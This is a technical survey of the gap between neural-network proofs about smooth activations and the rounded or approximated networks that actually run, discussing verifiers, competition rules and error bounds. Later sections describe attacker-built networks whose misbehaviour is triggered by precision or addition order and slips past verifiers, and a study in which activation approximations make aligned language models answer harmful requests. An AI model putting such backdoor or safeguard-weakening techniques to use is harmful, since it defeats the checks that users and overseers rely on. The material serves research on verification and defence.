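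Splitting also reduces the slack that might have happened to cover the executed activation. Where the sigmoid bends most, the lines for an interval of width 0.5 are about 0.003 apart, slightly less than the sigmoid error that Bryngelson measured on Apple's Neural Engine. At a width of 0.05, they are 0.00003 apart. Whatever the width, the lines touch the curve at the ends of the chord and at the tangent point, so there is no slack at those points.

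Other verifiers also enclose the real curve, but with different lines. DeepPoly uses the chord as the lower line between 1 and 2, but its upper line passes through the curve's right-hand end and has the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, here 0.105. This is valid because the sigmoid is steepest at 0 and flattens on both sides, so its smallest slope on any interval is at one of the ends. For sigmoid networks, Marabou starts with a loose enclosure, checks whether each counterexample lies on the real curve, and adds lines to exclude those that do not. On one sigmoid network for handwritten digits, DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 images, Marabou 65 and GenBaB 71. An attack found counterexamples for some of the others, so at most 93 could be verified.

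On another of the sigmoid networks, the published Marabou result was 96 verified images, although the attack left at most 92 that could be correctly verified. Shi and colleagues point out that the result therefore can't be entirely valid. A verifier can produce wrong results even when it encodes the right function.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Verifiers run in floating point, so the lines they compute may be slightly off. A carefully built tool rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that they still enclose the real-valued output. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. They use "practical soundness" to mean that the bounds contain the output of the deployed floating-point program, whatever order it adds numbers in.

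Tool developers do not always make clear which of these they mean. For example, PyRAT's developers promise "floating-point soundness on CPU", which could refer to PyRAT's own rounding or to the network's. PyRAT came third in the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The developers' description a year earlier, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), did not include the words "on CPU". In between, the team had moved its entry from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

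### Shape properties that execution breaks

The lines are correct only because of facts about the shape of the smooth function. Executed activations can lack each of the properties that verifiers use:

| Property | Use in a verifier | Executed activation that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Bounds the output on an interval from its two ends | SoftSign in single precision |
| Curvature | Determines which side of the curve a chord or tangent is on | Any table without interpolation, since it is a staircase |
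| Symmetry | Turns bounds for positive inputs into bounds for negative ones | TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit tanh, which can return −1 but not 1 |
| Outputs that sum to 1 | Keeps a softmax-weighted average between the smallest and largest value | 8-bit softmax, whose outputs can total 1.95 |

A verifier may also use an activation's range, for example by clipping a sigmoid's bounds to between 0 and 1. The 8-bit sigmoid table stays within that range. Exact GELU is not monotone. On the interval from −1.5 to 0, it equals −0.100 and 0 at the ends but falls to −0.170 in between, so a verifier has to account for the dip separately.

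The drop in single-precision SoftSign just above 15, mentioned earlier, comes from the denominator of $z/(|z|+1)$. Just below 16, single-precision numbers are $u=2^{-20}$ apart, but from 16 upwards they are $2u$ apart. Adding 1 to an input slightly above 15 crosses that boundary, so the hardware must round the denominator to a coarser grid than the numerator:

| Input | Denominator after rounding | Output |
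|---|---|---|
| $15$ | $16$ | 0.93750000 |
| $15+u$ | $16$ | 0.93750006 |
| $15+2u$ | $16+2u$ | 0.93750000 |
| $15+3u$ | $16+4u$ | 0.93749994 |
| $15+4u$ | $16+4u$ | 0.93750000 |

At $15+3u$, the exact denominator is halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up, which makes the quotient too small. Manino and colleagues give this input, about 15.0000029, as their counterexample. The slope is also wrong at this scale. Between 15 and the next representable number, the output rises by 1/16 of the change in input, which is sixteen times the slope of the smooth curve, and then it falls at the same rate.

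Manino and colleagues checked properties of this kind by running each function on every 32-bit input. Their collection, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 58 properties of eight functions in the C mathematical library, including the exponential, and 42 of them hold. It also has 57 properties of ten activations, of which 44 hold. The properties include monotonicity, symmetry, linear bounds such as $e^x\ge x+1$, limits on slopes, and inverses.

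The counts don't measure how inaccurate the functions are, because some of these properties fail far more easily than others. For example, the identity $\log(e^x)=x$ cannot hold at $x=100$ in single precision, because $e^{100}$ is too large to store. A verifier for sigmoid networks would not need that identity. Another library could also give different counts, since libraries differ in accuracy.

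### When a broken property invalidates a bound

A proof about $f$ still holds when $g$ is not monotone, because smooth SoftSign is. But reasoning that relies on monotonicity can fail for the executed function. For example, a verifier that runs single-precision SoftSign at 15 and $15+3u$, and assumes that all inputs in between give outputs between those two results, will miss the value 0.93750006 at $15+u$.

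The verifier can avoid this by using the shape of the smooth function and allowing for the error separately. Let $\psi$ be a smooth activation that never decreases, and let $\tilde\psi$ be its executed version, with $|\tilde\psi(z)-\psi(z)|\le e$ for every input from $l$ to $u$. Then

$$\psi(l)-e\;\le\;\tilde\psi(z)\;\le\;\psi(u)+e.$$

Only $\psi$ has to be monotone. The executed activation may wobble or move in steps, as long as it stays within $e$ of $\psi$. Similarly, a verifier can derive chords and tangents from the curvature of the smooth function, though not from that of a step function, and then move the lower line down and the upper line up by $e$.

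The size of the error a false assumption introduces depends on the property. For SoftSign near 15, the error is about 0.00000006, which matters only if a claim has almost no margin or if later layers amplify it. The error is much larger for the 8-bit tanh, at 0.0078. The largest tanh output is 127/128, so a verifier that relied on symmetry would compute a lower bound of −127/128, but the table can return −1.

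The softmax case is even worse. If an attention layer gives equal scores to 500 values that are all 1, the smooth layer returns 1, but with 8-bit softmax outputs it would return 1.95.

### What the file formats specify

The network's file does not settle which function the verifier should encode, because the ONNX definition of *Sigmoid* sets no limit on the error. Besides the formula and number types described earlier, the definition includes two small tests, whose expected values come from evaluating the formula in the numerical library NumPy. The latest of the operator's three versions added bfloat16. In that format, the number nearest to $\sigma(1)$ is 0.7305 and the next one up is 0.7344. The definition does not establish whether a runtime that returns 0.7344 has implemented *Sigmoid* correctly.

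For *Gelu*, the attribute that selects the erf or tanh form at least determines the formula. But ONNX also classes *Gelu* as a function, meaning an operator composed of simpler ones, and allows a runtime without its own *Gelu* to run those simpler operators instead. Two runtimes can therefore load the same file and round at different points in the calculation.

Verifiers read the property to be proved from a second file, usually written in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 had no way to specify whether the numbers in a query were real or floating-point. In version 2.0, each input and output has a declared type. Someone who declares them all `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the executed network. The query file is therefore the easiest place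 to find out which network a claim describes.

A query that declares the type `float32` concerns what the model computes in single precision, but ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no precise mathematical definition of what a file computes. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a set of definitions that somebody has to supply for each ONNX version. Until that theory fixes the order of additions and the method for computing the exponential, `float32` specifies a number format but does not determine exactly one function. The query also omits the ONNX version, so the solver has to take it from the model file, and Roy and colleagues stress that people should record it with every result.

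Integer formats specify representation more precisely, but Google's LiteRT specification still allows hardware to deviate slightly, so conforming implementations may not match bit for bit. Google offers tests with a tolerance for each operation, based on experience with several models, but considers it "impossible to provide any hard guarantees". A list of a sigmoid's 256 outputs on one phone therefore does not prove what another accelerator will return.

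Arm's TOSA standard comes closer to what a proof needs. *Main Conformance* (Symes, 2023), a change to that standard, revised the required precision of sigmoid and tanh so that chips could compute them from an exponential, and based the new limit on the exponential's. Because every conforming chip must meet this limit, it can serve as the $e$ in the inequality above without measuring each chip.

### "Holds" and "violated" in the verification competition

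VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives each tool an ONNX file, a property and a time limit. Most of its networks use ReLU, but several contain sigmoid or softmax. The tools' two definite answers, "holds" and "violated", refer to different functions.

A tool that answers "violated" has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2026 they used ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. A valid counterexample therefore shows how one network behaves when executed. No number of runs could confirm "holds" in the same way, so that answer depends on the tool's own model of the network. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so when tools disagree, "violated" is accepted only if it comes with a valid counterexample.

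Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two tools could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original constraints and the other about the relaxed ones. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that answered "holds".

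The new rule can still penalise a correct proof about $f$. Suppose the smooth network satisfies a property by a margin of 0.000001, but rounding in ONNX Runtime pushes the output just past the limit at one input. That input is a valid counterexample under the rules, so a tool that correctly proved the property for $f$ would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues accept that results this close to the limit can change with numerical details. They fixed the software version to make results reproducible and do not claim that it gives the only correct answer.

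Counterexamples can also stop working when the software changes. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C and reran the published counterexamples for 208 properties. For two of the properties, one with five counterexamples and the other with six, none still worked.

Some "holds" answers are not proofs. SobolBox, which took part in 2025 and 2026, estimates the range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers have included two benchmarks designed to catch faulty verifiers, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, which have known answers or hidden counterexamples. Both use only ReLU, so they do not test how a tool handles a sigmoid. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs for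 "holds" answers as a longer-term goal. Checking such a proof would expose errors in the tool's reasoning, but the proof would still be about whatever function the tool had encoded.

### Trained and inference models in aviation

Aviation certification also has to address the step from a trained network to one that runs on an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which engineers produce by adapting the trained model to the target platform. EASA has published a concept paper, and a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing a standard, ED-324. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, both documents set high-level objectives for confirming that the model achieves its intended function and maintains its training performance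 in the target environment.

A model can maintain its performance without computing the same function, as I-BERT's scores with a different GELU showed. An inference model could keep the trained model's average score but lack the robustness proved for the trained model. To apply the proof to the inference model, developers would have to show that the two models compute the same function, or bound the difference between them.

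In *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference, Jenn sets the stricter requirement that the executable must preserve the model's intended semantics. This is hard to show if the model's format does not define those semantics precisely. A working group formed in 2024 is therefore developing SONNX, a safety-related profile of ONNX. For each operator, the group writes a description for human readers and derives a formal specification from it. Critical Software, a company in the group, lists machine-checked verification and traceability between models and implementations among the aims. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues noted that the group had not announced a release date.

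A formal definition of sigmoid on the real numbers would remove ambiguity about $f$, but it would describe $g$ only if it also specified the arithmetic or bounded the error. The table below applies this distinction to the claims discussed so far.

| Claim | Function it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solver proves the property for line segments with no error term | Surrogate $s$ | Whether the property holds for $f$ or $g$ |
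| A verifier encloses the exact sigmoid between lines, or the query declares its numbers `real` | Smooth network $f$ | Every approximation and rounding in $g$, and sometimes the verifier's own rounding |
| A tool answers a query declared `float32` | The single-precision network, as the tool defines it | Whether the runtime uses the same order of additions and the same exponential |
| VNN-COMP accepts a counterexample without tolerance | $g$ at one input, in one version of ONNX Runtime | Other runtimes and chips |
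| An engineer tests an activation on every possible input | That activation in one library or chip | The sums between activations |
| An inference model keeps its test accuracy | $g$ on the test data | Every other input in a robustness region |

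## Evidence that proofs can fail on the network that runs

Since 2020, researchers have refuted robustness certificates by running the certified networks and finding images inside the certified region that received a different label. The networks in these experiments use ReLU, in one case with its output capped at 7. ReLU returns either its input or 0, so a computer evaluates it without error, and $f$ and $g$ differ only because of rounding in the weights, sums and products. The experiments therefore show the effect of rounding alone, without the error that a table or polynomial would add.

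### Inputs that refute a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program. They trained two small convolutional classifiers to resist perturbations, one on MNIST handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. The attacker could choose the images but not the network. The certificates covered changes to each pixel of up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

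A complete verifier is a good target because it should certify an image however small the margin is. The attack looks for images with almost no margin:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. The search aims for a brightness at which a further change of 0.0000001 would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to changing its label.
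3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that perturbed image, without leaving the permitted region. Keep the changes that reduce the margin, and stop when the running network changes its label.

The third step works because rounding makes the computed output irregular. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 0.000001, no ReLU changed phase, so the exact output would have followed a straight line, but the computed output fluctuated.

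They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution, all available through PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

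The Winograd algorithm uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors, and it was the easiest to attack on both datasets. Many attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before finding an image close enough to the edge. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin on the running network was below 0.00000083. In 18 of these, the network gave the wrong label before any random changes.

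Some of these 82 cases may not be failures of deployment. MIPVerify relies on a commercial solver that works in double precision and makes numerical errors, for which Jia and Rinard allowed 0.000003 in their search. That is larger than many of the margins involved, so some of the refuted claims may have been false of $f$ too. Bugs in a verifier can also lead it to prove claims that are false of $f$. The hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* (2024) revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, all well-established verifiers. Fixing such a bug would make the verifier right about $f$, but its proofs could still fail for $g$.

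Looser verifiers are harder to refute in this way. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds each ReLU between lines, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for images so close to the limit of robustness. To refute CROWN, they needed a stronger attacker, who could also choose the network's architecture and weights. They built a small network that CROWN certified even though all five implementations gave a different label for some permitted input.

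Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than a claim covers does not guarantee the claim, since an attacker who designs the network can also scale up its numerical errors. For example, a proof for perturbations of 0.1 would not guarantee a claim about 0.09999.

### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues call the question that a proof about $g$ has to answer the deployed verification problem. Let $\mathcal E$ stand for the deployment environment, including its number format, hardware, software and order of operations, and let $g(x)$, as before, be the set of outputs that can occur there. With the final layer of score differences described at the start, the task is to prove that

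$$\forall x\in D_{\mathcal E}\;\;\forall y\in g(x):\quad y\ge 0,$$

where $D_{\mathcal E}$ contains the inputs in the region that the environment can represent. A proof of this statement does not follow from a proof about $f$, nor the other way round. Rounding can push a small positive difference below 0, and it can also turn a small negative one into 0, which counts as safe.

A verifier that rounds its bounds outwards can still miss the deployed network's output, because the network may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, and a neuron adds 4, 4, 2, 1000 and −1000. From left to right, the running totals are 4, 8, 10, 1010 and 10. The machine can represent all of these exactly, so a verifier that adds in this order gets the interval from 10 to 10, which correctly encloses the exact sum. But if the network starts with 1000 and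 then adds 4, 4 and 2, the total is rounded back down to 1000 after each addition. Adding −1000 then gives 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every floating-point format and rounding mode in the IEEE 754 standard, if the environment allows every order of addition. Choosing a pessimistic order does not solve the problem. For instance, adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest result is NP-hard.

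To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues modified a published MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the network and knows something about where it will run. The modification adds a small component whose output depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, connected so that it changes the predicted labels in the chosen environment. The environment triggers this change, so the attacker does not need to tamper with any input.

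The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when triggered. One misbehaved in single precision and another in double precision. Three more were triggered by the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. One network misbehaved in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of 10, so a user could have switched the misbehaviour on or off by changing the batch size, which normally affects only speed.

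Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers, in ten configurations, with the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration missed the behaviour that depended on precision. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-dependent networks, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. Szász and colleagues consider the four successes lucky, because those verifiers do not guarantee that their bounds cover other orders.

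The hardest order-dependent network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments, so the verifiers missed an execution that could occur but that nobody observed. The precision result is more worrying in practice, because deployed networks usually default to single precision, while most of the verifiers ran in double precision, and a network that misbehaved in single precision passed verification.

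### Accident and sabotage

Neither study shows how often rounding breaks a certificate for an ordinary network and image. Manino and colleagues write that numerical discrepancies are "large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs" that verifiers produce. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides evidence that this depends heavily on who chose the weights.

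Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If $m(x)$ is the margin at $x$ and the permitted distance is $\varepsilon$, the certifier requires

$$m(x)>L\varepsilon$$

for every competing class. With a margin of 2, $L=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the margin can fall by at most 1.5 and the certifier accepts the image. The constant has to hold for all inputs, so it usually overstates the possible change, and one might hope that this caution absorbs rounding in the network. The certifier itself adds no rounding error, because it computes in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked correctness proof. A counterexample therefore has to come from the network's execution, which was not certain in Jia and Rinard's experiment.

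The three networks were fully connected ReLU classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Murray first looked for counterexamples at any distance. The search started from a test image, moved to the boundary between two classes, and looked there for a certified point with a differently labelled point within the certified radius. Murray stopped the search after it had found 30 such pairs for each network. In single precision the radii ranged from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Changing one pixel by one grey level out of 256 moves an image by 0.0039, so these failures are far too small to matter for photographs.

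The radii grew as the arithmetic became less precise. They were between $10^{-16}$ and $5\times10^{-15}$ in double precision, and between $4\times10^{-4}$ and $9\times10^{-3}$ in 16-bit floating point. The largest 16-bit radius is equivalent to changing one pixel by about two grey levels.

Murray then searched for other 8-bit images that refute the certificate of a real test image at the network's standard radius, which is the case a user would ask about. The search found none for the networks as trained, in single precision. It was incomplete, but there is a good reason it found none. In the numerical example above, the certified image has 0.5 to spare even if the margin falls as fast as $L$ allows, and single-precision rounding in these networks is much too small to use that up.

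The result changed when Murray gave the attacker control of the weights. The modified networks contain large biases in one layer and compensating biases in the next. These biases almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic, and the Lipschitz constant does not depend on biases, so the modification barely affects certification. In single precision, the cancellation leaves a rounding error. For example, single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. In the MNIST network, the modification increased the outputs' rounding error by about six orders of magnitude.

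| Dataset | Standard radius | Refuted certificates, network as trained | Refuted certificates, attacker's biases | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. An accuracy test would barely have revealed the change. The modified MNIST network scored 98.33%, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The other two networks lost less than two percentage points.

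Rounding therefore seems unlikely to make a certificate fail by accident when the user trained the network and runs it in single precision, at least for networks like these. Someone who can only submit images, as in Jia and Rinard's main experiment, also gains little from rounding errors, because the images in that experiment were so close to losing their certificates that a perturbation slightly over the limit would probably have changed the label anyway.

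But if the weights come from somebody else, as when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network, the supplier can choose weights for which the certificate means very little, and nobody can tell this from the certificate. Murray's own certifier, which also bounds the rounding error, accepts no images for the modified networks.

The reassuring part of Murray's result applies to rounding in single precision. An 8-bit sigmoid table can introduce an error of almost 0.01 at every neuron, and these errors can become comparable with a certificate's margin without deliberate sabotage.

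### Verdicts that change with the number of bits

Ordinary errors are larger in networks that use low-precision integer arithmetic. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) compared the robustness of one network in real arithmetic with its robustness after conversion to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits. No one had sabotaged the network, and the attacker could only perturb the input.

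Giacobbe and colleagues first showed that adding bits does not always bring a network's behaviour closer to the original's. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three (rounding ties up). A requirement that the value exceed 0.3 therefore holds for the exact number and with one or three fractional bits, but fails with two. They constructed a network with four hidden neurons in which a robustness claim similarly switches between holding and failing as bits are added. A proof for a version with one number of bits therefore does not cover versions with more or fewer.

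For the main experiment they trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and the capped version of ReLU. They allowed each pixel to change by 1 grey level for some test images and 2 for others. Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, analysed the network in real arithmetic, and a solver that models every bit analysed the integer versions. Both finished on 244 images for all five bit widths:

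| Bits | Robust in real arithmetic but not as executed | Robust as executed but not in real arithmetic | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

At 8 bits, 2.9% is 7 of the 244 images. The 6-bit figure exaggerates the danger of hidden failures, because the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images even without perturbation, which a simple accuracy test would have shown. These errors probably account for most of its broken proofs.

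The 10-bit network is a better example of a verification failure that accuracy does not reveal. It was slightly more accurate than the floating-point original, which scored 94.7%, but real-arithmetic verification wrongly classified one image as robust and another as not robust. Some images were also robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

The effect extends beyond robustness to fairness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained another network to predict students' mathematics scores and calculated how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest possible change was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout and was not lowest at the highest precision. An engineer who checked only the average error would have had no reason to suspect that gender could change the prediction more at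 6 bits.

### Proofs about approximated activations

A brief literature search turned up no published case of an approximated sigmoid, GELU or softmax invalidating a certificate for a trained network. Such failures are possible, since the property proved for the toy sigmoid network described earlier fails with TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit table. The evidence still lacks a demonstration on a realistic network, with a count of how many certificates fail.

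One likely reason is that complete verifiers, whose claims are the easiest to refute, mostly handle ReLU networks. Murray's theory also excludes sigmoid and tanh, because their floating-point versions round.

The closest published work either tests single functions or has no earlier proof to refute. Manino and colleagues tested single functions and found 13 activation properties that fail in single precision. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, analysed whole classifiers with sigmoid and ReLU activations as fixed-point programs. They searched for small images of vowels that the program would misclassify and confirmed 19 cases in MATLAB. These are real implementation failures, but Sena and colleagues looked for them directly in the code. They did not show whether the smooth network would have classified the same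 images correctly, so it is unclear whether the errors come from the arithmetic or from ordinary weaknesses of the classifier.

### Approximations and refusals in language models

Approximation can also change behaviour that no proof covers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used an automatic classifier to measure the share of 520 harmful instructions that a model answered instead of refusing. They measured general quality by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

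They considered three kinds of approximation. Polynomial methods replace functions such as GELU so that a server can run a model on encrypted data. Sparsification sets activations close to 0 to exactly 0, which lets the hardware skip the corresponding weights. Activation quantization stores the numbers passed between layers in 8 or 4 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, a selection of the results is:

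| Approximation | Perplexity | Harmful instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| BumbleBee (polynomials) | 11.28 | 20.56% |
| BOLT (polynomials) | 15.81 | 35.76% |
| TEAL, 10% of activations set to 0 | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| TEAL, 25% | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| TEAL, 50% | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| TEAL, 90% | 206.47 | 0.02% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit activations | 9.56 | 41.92% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit activations | 10.35 | 55.19% |

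Setting activations to 0 weakened the model's refusals before it degraded the quality of its text. With a quarter of the activations set to 0, perplexity hardly changed, but the model answered more than a quarter of the harmful instructions. With 90% set to 0, it produced harmless nonsense.

The paper's most prominent figure is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that approximations raised the share of harmful instructions answered from 0.19% to 69.23% with almost no effect on the model's usefulness. That figure comes from adding random noise at the strength that did the most harm, and the same noise raised perplexity from 8.05 to 14.79. The polynomial results call for similar caution, because they represented the polynomials' errors by equivalent noise. Only the polynomial methods replace the activation function itself, so the study has less direct evidence about approximate GELU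 than its title suggests. The sparsification results are the best evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful instructions while its perplexity stays nearly the same.

Across ten models, errors in the first few layers caused most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues also found that harmful prompts produce internal activations that are similar to each other and easy to distinguish from those of harmless prompts. In one Llama 2 model, noise reduced the average cosine similarity of the harmful prompts' activations (how closely they point in the same direction) from 0.52 to 0.40 and mixed them with the harmless ones. This may be why the model no longer refused.

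The paper's defence, QuadA, changes the training that teaches a model to refuse. During that training, the developer adds noise to the sensitive early layers, at the strength that had done the most harm, and adds a term that keeps the activations of harmful prompts close together. Under noise, models trained with QuadA answered at most 1.05% of the harmful instructions, compared with 36–81% for models trained without noise. QuadA also helped against prompts designed to trick a model into answering. For the most effective of these attacks, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 75.3% to 0.2%, whereas ordinary safety training on the same data reduced it only to 58.4%.

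None of these results refutes a proof, because nobody had proved that the original models would refuse every harmful request. QuadA does not provide such a proof either. Zhang and colleagues tested it under the same kinds of random noise they used in training. But the error of a real table or polynomial is a fixed function of its input and could push activations in a consistent direction.

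## Carrying a proof over to the executed activation

Suppose a verifier proves that the output of the analysed network $f$ stays at least 0.02 inside the safe set. If the output of the executed network $g$ is also proved to stay within 0.02 of $f$'s output, then $g$ is safe too. This transfer argument needs a margin and a bound on the difference that holds at every input in the region, since an average over test data could hide a large difference at a single input. The argument also works for violations. If $f$ misses the safe set by more than the bound at an input that the device can represent, $g$ misses it too.

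### How an activation's error grows

Layer $\ell$ of the smooth network computes the pre-activations $a_\ell=W_\ell z_{\ell-1}+b_\ell$ and then the outputs $z_\ell=\psi(a_\ell)$. The executed network computes a slightly different pre-activation $\tilde a_\ell$ and applies its own activation $\tilde\psi$. For a single neuron,

$$|\tilde\psi(\tilde a)-\psi(a)|\;\le\;|\tilde\psi(\tilde a)-\psi(\tilde a)|\;+\;|\psi(\tilde a)-\psi(a)|.$$

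The first term on the right is the difference between the two activations at the same input. Its largest value, $e_\ell$, includes both approximation and rounding error. The second term is at most $L\,|\tilde a-a|$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of $\psi$, its Lipschitz constant. $L$ is 1/4 for sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU.

The pre-activations differ because the previous layer's outputs were already wrong and because the sum itself rounds. Let $d_\ell$ be the largest error in any output of layer $\ell$, let $\|W_\ell\|$ be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, and let $\rho_\ell$ bound the rounding error in a pre-activation. Then

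$$d_\ell\;\le\;L\,\bigl(\|W_\ell\|\,d_{\ell-1}+\rho_\ell\bigr)+e_\ell .$$

The derivation uses $\psi(\tilde a)$ as the intermediate term because using $\tilde\psi(a)$ would require a Lipschitz constant for the executed activation. An 8-bit table has no such constant, since its output can jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

For the 8-bit sigmoid table with an input scale of 1/16, $e_\ell + L\rho_\ell$ stays below about 0.0098. If the absolute weights entering each neuron sum to at most 8, the error from earlier layers at most doubles in each layer, and the bounds for the first three layers are 0.0098, 0.0294 and 0.0686. If they sum to at most 2, the error from earlier layers shrinks by at least half in each layer, and the bound stays below 0.0196 however deep the network is. The growth in the first case is a worst case, because it assumes that every neuron has the largest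 possible error and that none of the errors cancel.

### Two steps or one

A proof about the surrogate $s$ can carry over to the executed activation $g$ in two steps, from $s$ to $f$ and then from $f$ to $g$. It can also carry over directly, by comparing $g$ with the line segments.

For example, a network might output $y=3a-2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two sigmoid units. We assume that their pre-activations always lie exactly on the table's grid, the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375, so rounding them adds no error. The surrogate joins points on the sigmoid with 32 line segments of equal width between −8 and 8, which gives an error of at most 0.003 per unit. A verifier has proved that $y\ge0.02$ for this surrogate, without an error term.

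In the first step, the surrogate's errors can change $y$ by at most $(3+2)\times0.003=0.015$, so $f$ keeps a margin of 0.005. In the second step, the table adds an error of up to 0.0036 per unit, with the maximum at its clamped top code, and this can change $y$ by another 0.018. The guaranteed lower bound for $g$ is then −0.013, so the proof does not cover $g$.

This does not show that $g$ is unsafe. In the second step, $y$ falls by the full amount only if the table returns a value 0.0036 too high for $b$, but clamping only lowers outputs and rounding raises them by at most 0.002. The errors also peak at different places, the surrogate's near ±1.25 and the table's at 7.9375.

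The direct route accounts for this by comparing the table with the line segments at all 256 codes. The largest gap is 0.00393, at codes 21 and −21. Five times this gap is 0.0197, so $y$ is at least 0.0003 on $g$. The proof carries over, but only just, and the argument doesn't use the exact sigmoid.

Tracking the sign of the error tightens the bound further. Between 1 and 2, the table is at most 0.0019 below the segments and at most 0.0040 above them. If the verifier has shown that both pre-activations lie in this range, the output can fall by at most $3\times0.0019+2\times0.0040=0.0137$, which leaves a margin of about 0.006.

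In a deeper network, the same recursion works for the direct route with the segments in place of $\psi$. The Lipschitz constant of the piecewise-linear function is the slope of its steepest segment, which never exceeds the steepest slope of the curve when the segments join points on the curve. The direct gap is also never larger than the sum of the two separate errors, so the direct bound is at least as good as the two-step one. The two-step route is still convenient for a company that ships one network on several devices, because the company can prove the property once for $f$ and then needs only an error bound for each device.

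### Finding the error constant

Running the activation on every possible input, as described earlier, also establishes $e$ for 8-bit codes, 16-bit codes and 32-bit floating-point numbers. To compare the activation with $\psi$, the engineer needs reference values with a known error. Comparing it with line segments is simpler, because their endpoints are stored numbers and the engineer can compute the gap using exact fractions.

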